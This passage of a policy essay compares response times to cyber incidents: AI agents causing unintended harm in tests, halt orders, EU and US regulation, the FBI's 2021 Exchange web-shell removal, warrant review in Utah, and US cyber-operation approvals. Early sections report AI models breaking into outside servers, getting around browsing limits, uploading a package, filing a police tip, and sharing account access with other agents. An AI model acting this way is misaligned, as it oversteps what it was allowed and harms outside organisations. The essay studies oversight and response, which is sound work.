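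The delay did little harm in this case. An old murder investigation rarely depends on a few hours, and the spam label kept the tip away from detectives. If they had received it, they might have spent days on it and raised a family's hopes for nothing.

The spam label is less reassuring for anyone who wants AI systems to warn the police, because a true warning sent through the same form might have ended up in the same folder. If the police respond by checking every tip from a machine, false tips will delay true ones. For example, if an office can check 24 tips a day and AI agents submit 240 false ones overnight, a true warning that arrives next waits ten days. In the hospital example, even an alert after four hours left the police no time for a queue. With an authorised channel like the one Slavkovik and her colleagues sketch, the police could at least identify which system sent a report and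 who is responsible for it.

Claude had taken other unintended actions besides the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

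### What a halt order can reach

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. AISI needed an hour, but that included finding out what had happened, whereas OpenAI's figure counts only the time after the order. If Anthropic had had such a system in July, it would have saved at most a day out of about twelve weeks.

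Hutchins gives speeds of 30 to 400 tokens a second for leading models. At those speeds, a model can write roughly 1,000 to 14,000 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for dozens of short commands. The fastest criminal in CrowdStrike's data reached a second computer in 27 seconds. But in runs that last ten hours or more, 35 seconds would seldom decide the outcome.

Cutting off the output is also more dependable than telling the model to stop. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder came immediately before the next step, in 40% when three steps came in between, and in none without a reminder. In other replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet connection was real. The model's output then mentioned much more often that the target might be real, but its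 actions barely changed. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live and public kept the model from uploading the package by its original route.

A halt order does not undo what the model has already done elsewhere. It can't take back copied login details or remove a tip from a police database, and the PyPI package would have stayed online after the model stopped if PyPI had not removed it. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used the messages. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the first agent had left. A developer's halt order also does not stop a copy of the model running on somebody else's computers.

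Developers have also stopped work for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Those 11 days gave staff time to repair the containment. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Measures like these lengthen what Schwartau called the protection time.

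A company can lift such a pause as easily as it imposed it, even if outsiders think the danger remains, and only a government can force a developer to stop.

### The American order of 12 June

The United States government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models once, six weeks before Anthropic found the break-ins. The Commerce Department gave the order on 12 June using export controls, which govern what companies may sell or send abroad. Claude Fable 5 had gone on general release three days earlier. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

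Export controls let a government act quickly, because the department needs no judge and can tell a single company by letter that it must have a licence. In August 2022 it did this to the chipmaker Nvidia for certain sales to China and Russia, with immediate effect. But outsiders can hardly check such a decision. An executive order from the same month had described government access to new models before release as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, nevertheless called the outcome a "de facto" licensing system in October 2026. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

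The order cannot have been a response to the break-ins, because Anthropic did not yet know about them and the first victims it contacted had noticed nothing. But the January incident and at least one of the others had already happened. In June, the government could therefore act quickly against Anthropic's models, but it almost certainly lacked the information to know where to act.

Withdrawing a product probably would not have prevented these incidents either. They happened in tests, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, and a developer can still test a model after withdrawing it from customers. An order to prevent them would have had to cover the test environments, and an official could have written one only after learning that those environments had an open internet connection.

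### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission had the information early because OpenAI and Anthropic published it in July. A few days later, on 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the office had first reviewed documents the companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing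 the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026), and no formal investigation had begun, 138 days after the first disclosure. Any resulting fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Almost all of this was authorisation time, and part of the difficulty is that the Commission may not have authority at all. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, with some arguing that its research exemption excludes such tests. Settling that question beforehand could make the next response faster.

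The wait made little difference to the organisations already affected, because the developers had stopped the tests in July. The danger was that another incident would happen during the wait, and at least one did, when the OpenAI research model got limited internet access in September. OpenAI itself responded with the pause.

Deciding more slowly also has an advantage, because the first explanation of an incident may be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, since Claude had kept describing its surroundings as simulated. It withdrew that judgement 41 days later, on 9 September. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, and they took 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted them that way in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded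 that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. A regulator deciding in the first week whether the models were safe to use would have relied on the earlier account. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks.

That is a reason to take time over penalties and permanent rules, but a poor one for delaying a temporary halt. Anthropic and AISI both imposed temporary halts before they understood what had gone wrong.

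### Deadlines for reporting

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The limit is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

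California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline both start when the developer learns of the incident, not when the model acts. Anthropic identified the three break-ins on Friday 24 July and disclosed them publicly six days later, within California's deadline. New York's would have expired on Monday 27 July, the day Anthropic contacted the victims. The January incident was made public at most 39 days after it was discovered. A 15-day deadline could have cut that delay by up to 24 days and a 72-hour deadline by up to 36, but neither would have shortened the six months or more in which nobody noticed the incident.

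It is also unclear how many of these cases a developer would have to report. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes a company's data may not qualify.

Even a 72-hour deadline is more than twice as long as Anthropic's longest run, so a report filed at the deadline would usually arrive after the agent had finished. The report could still help the authorities warn other developers, as OpenAI's disclosure did in July. To stop a run in progress, somebody has to notice it within hours, and a duty to monitor high-risk tests live would help more with that than a shorter reporting deadline.

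## The FBI's removal of web shells in 2021: a warrant five weeks after disclosure

A developer can stop its own AI model without asking anyone, but a hacked server usually belongs to a victim, and the police need the victim's consent or a judge's permission to change anything on it. In April 2021 the FBI got a judge's permission for hundreds of American email servers at once and deleted the hackers' files without asking the owners. By then the attacks had been going on for over three months and had been public for more than five weeks.

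The files were *web shells*, which the FBI (2021) defined in a notice to companies as code on a server that enables remote administration. An intruder leaves a small script in one of the server's folders. Later the intruder opens the script's address over the internet, enters a password and sends commands for the server to run. Repairing the flaw that first let the intruder in does not remove the web shell.

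### How the attacks spread

The servers ran Microsoft Exchange, which many companies and public bodies use to handle their own email. An attacker who combined several flaws could take over any Exchange server reachable from the internet without a password. The early dates below come from *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), an analysis by the Slovak security company ESET, and the later ones come from the FBI and the Justice Department.

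| Date in 2021 | Event | Days since the first known attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | First known attack | 0 |
| 5 January | The researcher Orange Tsai reports the flaws to Microsoft | 2 |
| 28 February | ESET sees a second group using them | 56 |
| 2 March | Microsoft discloses the attacks and releases a patch | 58 |
| 3 March | Many more groups begin scanning for vulnerable servers | 59 |
| 10 March | The FBI and CISA publish joint advice | 66 |
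| 31 March | A scan finds hundreds of web shells still in place | 87 |
| 9 April | First day on which the FBI asked to act | 96 |
| 13 April | The Justice Department announces the operation | 100 |

Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a group it called Hafnium, which it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group at first chose its targets carefully, seeking valuable intelligence, and then widened the campaign. One researcher suspected that it had automated the break-ins. Several other spy groups were using the same flaws before the patch came out, so they cannot have learned of the flaws by studying the patch. ESET could not tell how these groups had obtained the method.

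The disclosure let owners protect their servers, but it also helped other attackers find the flaws. Within hours of the patch, one group began attacks that reached about 650 servers in three days. By 10 March, ESET had found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, counting only servers that ran its own products. The press reported at the time that at least 60,000 Microsoft customers were affected.

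This was much slower than Slammer, but still far too fast for anyone to get a warrant for each server before the hackers reached it.

### What the FBI deleted and what it left

Most owners who found web shells removed them during March. Hundreds of shells remained on American servers at the end of the month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). One of the early groups had installed all of them. Each had its own file name and location, so owners couldn't search for a known name, and many probably lacked the skill to find them another way.

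The FBI deleted only these web shells. It did not install Microsoft's patch, so hackers could break into an unpatched server again the same day. Nor did it look for other malicious software that intruders might have installed through the shells. Some of the intruders had had three months to move to other machines, which would have taken a criminal less than two hours at the breakout times CrowdStrike has measured.

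The removal came far too late to prevent the theft of email in January and February, but it could still stop other attackers from using the web shells. ESET saw a cryptocurrency-mining group installing its programs on servers that others had already hacked, and suspected that the group was taking over their web shells. By mid-March, criminals were also using the Exchange flaws to spread ransomware. An owner whose email had been stolen in February could still lose the whole network to ransomware in May, and this second threat window lasted as long as the shell stayed on the server.

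The deletion most helped owners who had installed the patch but missed the web shell. There were probably many of them, since Microsoft reported in late March that 92% of Exchange servers worldwide had the patch or a temporary fix. But the servers on the FBI's list may have been less likely than average to be patched, because owners who couldn't find a web shell may also have been slow to install patches.

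### From evidence to notice

The court papers, which the Justice Department attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), show five steps:

1. Evidence: victims told the FBI about break-ins, and the FBI assembled a list of web shells that appeared to be in the United States. The scan of 31 March showed which of them were still there.
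2. Affidavit: an agent explained under oath why the break-ins were crimes, why the servers counted as damaged and where they were. The FBI had already tried the delete command on a server of its own, where it removed the shell and nothing else. It had also briefed an outside expert.
3. Judge: the application went to a federal court in Houston. The agent asked for fourteen days, starting on about 9 April, with permission to act at any hour.
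4. Execution: agents opened each web shell with its password, copied it as evidence and sent a command through it that made the server delete it. The warrant did not let them copy anything else or change how the server worked.
5. Notice: normally the police must give the owner a copy of the warrant. The FBI asked to wait until 9 May, because hackers who heard about the plan could have altered the shells first. In the end the Justice Department published the papers on 13 April, and the FBI began emailing the owners or their internet providers.

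Microsoft's disclosure came 38 days before the first day of the warrant, and 29 of those days had passed by the time of the scan. The agent wrote the final affidavit, and the judge read it, in the remaining nine days at most. Execution took no more than four days. (The FBI dates the whole operation to 13 April, while other accounts have it starting a few days earlier.)

The delay came from the FBI's reliance on owners to clean their own servers for most of March, more than from the judge. Thousands of owners did so. If the FBI had applied for a warrant on 12 March, it could have protected the remaining servers four weeks sooner, but it would also have had to enter thousands of servers whose owners were about to clean them.

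The Exchange operation also seems to have been the first in which the Justice Department used criminal law to enter victims' computers on a large scale. In *No Server Left Behind* (2021), Alex Iftimie, a former national security official there, writes that in earlier cases the department had usually taken over the criminals' own servers or cut their connection to the victims. In 2011, for example, it replaced the servers behind a malicious program called Coreflood. When infected computers connected for instructions, the new servers sent the program a command to stop, though owners could opt out.

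Iftimie admits that the operation is uncomfortable. The police don't normally use a warrant to break into a crime victim's home when they could knock on the door. He defends the operation because many of the remaining victims were small or medium-sized businesses, the FBI probably had no quick way of reaching them all, and a judge had checked the plan. The warrant's narrow scope strengthens his case, because installing patches as well would have protected the servers better, but the FBI could have taken down a company's email with a faulty patch.

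The judge only needed evidence that somebody had committed a crime and that the shells were part of it, so the FBI did not have to identify the hackers first. The American government formally blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security on 19 July, more than three months after the FBI had deleted the shells.

### One judge in place of 94

The United States has 94 federal court districts, and until December 2016 a judge could generally approve searches only within one of them. This limit worked for houses and cars but poorly for hacked computers, because a hacking group's victims may be spread across the country and investigators may not know where a computer is. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes a 2013 case in which a judge in Houston refused to let the government search a suspect's computer remotely, partly because nobody could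 show that it was in the district.

The judiciary then changed Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. One judge can now approve a remote search if a suspect has used technical means to hide where the computer is, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The FBI relied on the second condition. It named eight districts, from Massachusetts to Idaho, and argued that an unauthorised web shell counts as damage because it impairs the integrity of the server.

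Leslie Caldwell, who then headed the Justice Department's criminal division, wrote in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants for Certain Remote Searches* that without the change, agents might have needed up to 94 warrants. For an operation like the one against the web shells, the slowest judge matters more than the number of warrants. The FBI wanted to surprise the hackers, so it could hardly delete the shells in Texas while it waited for a judge in Idaho. If 93 judges had signed within an hour and the last had taken a week, the FBI would have had to start a week late or give up the surprise.

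Senator Ron Wyden, who tried to stop the change, warned that the government could now hack thousands or even millions of computers, including victims' computers, with a single warrant. Caldwell answered that the amendment changed only which judge could decide, and that agents still had to show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. Both were right about the Exchange case, in which one judge let the FBI into hundreds of victims' servers, though on strong evidence and under narrow limits. But the rule sets no maximum number of computers, so much depends on how carefully the judge reviews each application.

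The change took the courts and Congress three years of hearings and committee votes. This was also authorisation time, but it came before the attack.

### Three minutes in Utah

The best evidence on how judges read warrant applications comes from Utah, where police file nearly all of them through an electronic system. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025), De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley examined 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The system records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it, when the judge decides and when the officer serves the warrant. Other states may record the times of submission and decision, but the opening time is needed to separate how long an application sat unopened from how long the judge spent on it.

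The median review, from opening to decision, took three minutes and three seconds. One in ten reviews took a minute or less. Judges approved about 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually. Maximo Langer notes in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, that the 98% figure falls to about 97% if it includes applications that officers withdrew before a judge could review them.

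The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved. The median approved application had 979 words, and the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds. To read that many words in that time, a judge would have to read about 345 words a minute, compared with 238 for an average adult, and would have no time left to think. More tellingly, the length of an application had almost no bearing on how long the judge took, with a correlation of 0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none.

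Judges and lawyers objected that many applications are routine. The most common are standard-form applications for a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver, but leaving these out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Another objection was that judges sensibly skip the standard passages, but the correlation stayed just as low when the researchers counted only the words that stated the facts. The researchers also read a sample of approved warrants and found some that were too vague or relied on uncorroborated claims.

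As the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows how long a proper review should take, and a judge may sometimes find enough in the first paragraph to decide. But their measured times include any interruptions after a judge opens an application, so the true reading times may be even shorter.

A judge would probably take longer to review a request like the FBI's. Utah judges spent a median of almost seven minutes on applications they denied, so they seem to slow down when something looks wrong. A request to delete files from hundreds of victims' computers looks very unusual. The data also leave out the few applications that officers still submit on paper, often in complex and prominent cases. The Houston judge's reading time is not public.

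If the judge had spent three hours on the affidavit instead of three minutes, it would have added about three hours to a delay of 38 days, so it makes little sense to save time on the reading. A careful judge is also one of the few people who might catch a mistake in evidence from an AI system, such as an innocent company's server on a list of hacked ones, and a judge who skims would probably miss it.

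### Preparing the application

Courts have saved much more time by removing the need for officers and judges to meet in person. Before Iowa introduced electronic warrants, an officer who needed a warrant at night had to find a judge, and the officer or the judge might have to drive 45 minutes or more each way. One judge remembered meeting an officer in a shop's parking lot while Christmas shopping. The Iowa Judicial Branch estimates that a paper warrant took between 30 minutes and two hours, while an electronic one takes five to ten minutes of a judge's time.

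Judges apparently read paper applications no more slowly than electronic ones. De Figueiredo and his co-authors cite a study in which observers sat in on 84 warrant hearings in 1980. The median hearing lasted two minutes and 12 seconds.

| What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|
| Utah: judge opens an application and decides | 3 minutes (median) |
| Iowa: judge's time for an electronic warrant | 5 to 10 minutes |
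| Iowa: completing a paper warrant | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Exchange: from the scan to the first permitted day | 9 days |
| Exchange: from the disclosure to the first permitted day | 38 days |

The Iowa figures are a court's rough estimates, and neither state measured how long the officer spent collecting evidence and writing. An officer in Utah picks a template and fills in the facts, but in 2021 the FBI had no template for what it wanted to do. It had to identify the servers, work out a legal argument, test the command and get the Justice Department's approval. A second operation of the same kind could reuse the argument and much of the text, so it might be ready in a few days.

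An AI system that alerts the police could attach the evidence in the form an affidavit requires, with times, addresses and the original records. That might save hours of writing, but an agent would still have to check the facts before swearing to them.

### Across borders

The FBI's warrant covered only servers in the United States, although ESET had found web shells in more than a hundred other countries. The FBI could share what it knew with the authorities in those countries, but they had to act under their own laws.

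Police traditionally get evidence from abroad through *mutual legal assistance*. They send a request to their own government, which passes it to the other government. Officials there check it, a prosecutor takes it to a local court, and the answer comes back the same way. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Within the EU, a simplified procedure gives the receiving country 30 days to accept a request and another 90 to carry it out.

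Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has offered a much shorter route. An authority in one member state can send an order directly to an internet company's representative in another, and the company has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Companies from outside the EU must comply if they offer services there. A judge in the issuing country must first approve any order for the content of messages. Police who urgently need to know who is behind an account can in some cases send the order first and seek approval within 48 hours, if their national law allows this.

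Eight hours is still long compared with many attacks. In the hospital example, the AI system raised the alert five hours after the break-in. If the police had sent an emergency order immediately, the company could lawfully have waited until hour 13 to answer, three hours after the encryption. The answer would only have given the police information, such as who rents the foreign server, and they would have needed another order to shut the server down. An emergency has to involve an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or to infrastructure on which lives depend. A hospital probably qualifies, but most companies with encrypted files would have to wait the full ten days.

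Informal channels can be faster. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep a contact point open day and night, through which they can ask one another to have data preserved. American law also lets a company hand over data voluntarily if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. After the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, Microsoft took 45 minutes to give the FBI the emails of two suspects on behalf of the French authorities.

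Criminals have exploited the speed with which companies answer emergency requests from police. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers and forged such requests. An employee with minutes to answer can hardly check whether the officer is real, and checking is likely to get harder as AI systems start to send requests and warnings of their own.

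### When police may act before a judge does

American police may search without a warrant if waiting for one would probably lead to a death or let somebody destroy the evidence. In 2007 Utah's highest court applied this *exigent circumstances* exception to a driver's blood test, because the body breaks down alcohol while the officer looks for a judge. The state then introduced its electronic warrants, partly so that officers would seldom need the exception. Police find it harder to argue that they had no time to get a warrant when a judge can answer faster.

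FBI agents used the exception across a border in November 2000. They had lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview and recorded their passwords. After the arrest, the agents copied files from the hackers' computers in Russia because an accomplice could have deleted them at any moment. They got a warrant before reading the files. An American court accepted this, but Russia later opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

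The exception would have been a poor basis for the Exchange operation, because after a month of public warnings the FBI could hardly have argued that it had no time to see a judge. It might fit better if agents saw ransomware spreading through a hospital and could stop it with one command. Even then, they would need the command ready, and courts may view changing a victim's computer differently from copying a suspect's files.

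### Botnets after 2021

The FBI has used the 2016 rule against several botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that one operator controls. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerns the KV Botnet, a network of small-office and home routers that state-sponsored hackers had used to hide their activity. The FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers' connection to the hackers, in an operation the Justice Department announced in January 2024. Blocking the connection went a step further than the Exchange operation, but restarting a router undid the block.

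An operation in September 2024 moved much faster once it began. With a court's permission, the FBI took control of the servers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 cameras, routers and other devices, which the FBI linked to a Chinese company. When the operators noticed, they tried to move the devices to new servers and flooded the FBI's systems with traffic. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents and their partners found the new servers within hours, and that the operators then gave up the botnet.

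The hours for the botnet and the weeks for the web shells measure different things, so comparing them does not show a great improvement. The botnet had existed for years, and the FBI had studied it and prepared its court papers before the operators knew they were a target. The FBI had a similar head start against the ransomware group Hive, but in March 2021 it had to start from Microsoft's announcement.

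Taking control of the servers does not remove the malware from victims' computers, however. When police took over Emotet in January 2021, they arranged for infected machines to download a harmless replacement file the next time they contacted the servers. The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) told a court that about 2,000 American computers had received the file between 26 January and 19 February. Thousands of others infected during the previous ten months had not, and the latest warrant had expired, so the FBI had to ask the judge for another.

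## US approval of military and private hacking, 2012 to 2026: who must sign

The judge in Houston could let the FBI into servers in Idaho, but not into one in Germany. If the computer behind an attack is abroad, the American government can ask the other country to seize it or can hack it without asking. U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, does much of this hacking. Its officers usually don't need a judge's approval, but they have often needed the agreement of several other agencies.

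Each agency has its own reason to want a say. Attackers rent space from ordinary hosting companies, so the target may share a machine with other customers' data. An intelligence agency may already be reading the attacker's messages there and would lose its source if the military wiped the server. Diplomats would have to explain the intrusion to the host country, and the FBI needs that country's police for other investigations. Military hackers can judge fairly well whether a command will delete the wrong folder, but not whether the operation will make a country such as Germany slower to share intelligence about terrorists.

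### The 2012 directive

President Obama set the rules in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The directive was top secret, but Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it to *The Guardian*, which published it in June 2013, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*.

The directive, whose full text is the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, left owners free to defend their own networks. It applied mainly to operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines elsewhere. A disputed proposal could go through four stages:

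1. The agency that wanted to act checked its plan with the others, including the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, so that they would not disrupt one another's work. Officials call this *deconfliction*.
2. Unsettled policy questions went to a working group on cyber operations and then to a committee of all the departments concerned.
3. If they still disagreed, the question rose to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, made up of their heads.
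4. The president personally had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths and major damage, but also retaliation and serious harm to foreign policy.

The government also normally needed consent from any country where it expected effects. The president could waive this requirement, and there were exceptions for self-defence and for military actions he had already approved.

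Corn (2021), a former chief lawyer of Cyber Command, writes in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* that deliberations over cyber operations used to take "months to years". He quotes a Joint Staff general who complained that under PPD-20 "anyone could stop the process at any point".

In emergencies, PPD-20 let the secretary of defense order an "Emergency Cyber Action" without waiting for the president, to prevent imminent deaths or damage with a lasting national impact. The action had to be limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the secretary had to report it as soon as feasible. An attack on a single hospital might have qualified if patients were about to die, but the theft of a company's files would not have. Acting in time also required getting the case to the secretary quickly and already having a way into the attacker's server.

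### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented approval from those years is for Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 attack on the media network of Islamic State (ISIS). Most of the dates below come from declassified documents put in order in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018). The planned launch date comes from *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017), a *Washington Post* article that drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials.

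| Date in 2016 | Step | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Order to form the task force | 0 |
| 12 September | Written concept of the operation | 130 |
| End of September | Planned launch | about 148 |
| 4 November | Agreed plan for notifying others | 183 |
| 8 November | Authorisation | 187 |
| 9 November | Cyber Command's order to its own units | 188 |

The task force spent the first four months mostly on preparation. It got into the network with deceptive emails, among other methods, and found that ISIS ran its media operation through ten core accounts and servers, according to NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019). These were spread around the world and also held civilian material, so the hackers ran small trial missions for months to show that they could delete ISIS files from a server without touching, for example, hospital records stored there.

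The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might host ISIS material, and did not want to warn them before acting there. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his commanders argued that they already had the authority to act, that they would harm nobody else, and that a warning could leak to ISIS. The director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA, FBI and State Department wanted to notify at least the allies. Germany was an especially sensitive case because Snowden's documents had led to reports that the Americans had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The government eventually notified about 15 countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six.

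Part of the dispute was about espionage, a part that a former official called "a classic debate of collect vs destroy" (Volz, 2020, *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*).

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment* describes a procedure in which each mission needed a legal review, a political-military assessment, an estimate of the intelligence it would gain or lose, and a concept of operations. When other agencies formally refused to agree, Cyber Command's head took the matter to the secretary of defense, and the Deputies and Principals Committees met repeatedly until they agreed on a changed plan.

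The authorisation came 57 days after the written concept and about 39 days after the planned launch. The 39-day figure depends on Nakashima's sources, because the censors blacked out the dates in the assessment and Volz could not determine the length of the delay. Once the operators had permission, they moved quickly. On the first night they had almost nothing to show after six minutes, knew after fifteen that they were on course, and worked through the rest of the target list in five or six hours.

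The effect of the delay is less clear. The assessment says the time spent on objections prevented Cyber Command from doing something, now blacked out, "as originally designed", but it also concludes that the settlement still let the operation achieve its effect at the right time. ISIS had been publishing propaganda for years, so 39 more days probably added little to the total. But Cyber Command had coordinated the operation with the offensive to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul, which began on 17 October, three weeks before the authorisation.

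Officials also disagree on how well the operation worked. About a month into it, American intelligence officers concluded that ISIS was restoring the material or moving it to new servers, but people who had seen later reviews told NPR that most of the servers were still down after six months. A researcher at the security firm Flashpoint told Nakashima that ISIS propaganda had dipped from mid-October. The dip began more than three weeks before the authorisation, so it must have been started either by the trial missions or by something else, such as the deaths of ISIS cameramen and editors in the war.

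### What changed in 2018

The Trump administration replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), partly because of frustration over Glowing Symphony. The text is still classified. According to Corn, the memorandum lets the president delegate well-defined powers to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The department that receives the power, rather than the White House's National Security Council, then runs the consultation with other agencies. Those agencies can still object, but they have presumably lost much of their power to block an operation by delaying a decision.

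In 2018, Congress defined secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the rules for covert action. An official told C4ISRNET that this would speed up approvals (*Defense officials taking advantage of new cyber authorities*, 2018).

Officials say the new approval process worked. In C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019), a senior defence official counted "less than two fingers" of operations in eight to ten years under the old process and "many more" in the months since August 2018. Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, thought the first number seemed implausibly low, because Cyber Command had been attacking ISIS throughout 2016. The number could be right if the official counted that whole campaign as one operation, or left out operations in support of a war. The command carried out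 more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

These figures count operations and do not measure how long anyone waited for approval. The number could also have risen because Cyber Command had more experienced staff and a new strategy of confronting opponents continuously. Measuring the change in speed would require the dates on which officers proposed each operation and received permission, before and after 2018. Nobody outside the government can time these approvals even to the month, although researchers could time Utah's judges to the second. Congress waited more than a year to see NSPM-13, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. Approvals very plausibly became faster, but the size of the gain is unknown.

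### The dispute over bringing reviews back

In 2022 the Biden administration reconsidered the delegation. White House official Anne Neuberger said the aim was to make sure the military used its cyber weapons appropriately and had them ready when needed, according to Defense One's *The Biden Administration Wants To Standardize How the U.S. Conducts Cyber Operations* (2022). The White House then brokered an agreement that gave diplomats a better view of the Pentagon's cyber operations, according to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*.

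Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, protested that hostile operations already moved at "extraordinary speed" and that nobody could seriously think "more speed bumps help" (WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022)). Corn had argued more fully the year before that failing to decide is a decision, and that a process is badly designed if an agency can block an operation without answering for the result. He also expected automated attacks and defences to engage each other in nanoseconds.

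Corn's point about accountability is strong, but the one about nanoseconds applies to a secretary of defense as much as to a committee. Both would be too slow for an exchange that short, and only software with standing permission could take part. Delegation helps when a committee would need weeks and the attack leaves hours or days.

Defenders of review answer that operators cannot see all the harm they may do. The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware* lists conflicts with diplomacy and espionage, and tension with the countries whose networks the military passes through. Glowing Symphony partly supports their argument. The Pentagon insisted that nobody else's data would be harmed, and may well have been right, but its assurance did not cover the CIA's sources or relations with Germany. A pause can also expose a mistaken target, as another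 minute might have done for the crew of the Vincennes.

Neither side has much public evidence. Plans for harmful operations that a review stopped are probably still secret, as are attacks that succeeded because permission came too late. The Glowing Symphony documents show that officials spent some of the 57 days deciding whether to tell an ally before acting on its territory. That question had little to do with ISIS in particular, and they could have settled it in advance. PPD-20 had called for such advance guidance, requiring each policy decision to be broad enough to apply to later proposals with similar risks.

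### Private companies and two signatures

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them on the government's behalf. The programme's two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts.

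The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Activity aimed at Americans must first have any court order the law requires. A company that finds it has accidentally entered an American's system must stop at once and report it. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) that this is not permission to "hack back", meaning a victim still may not break into the attacker's computers on its own authority.

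The companies might not do the hacking themselves. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", so companies might only find targets and build tools.

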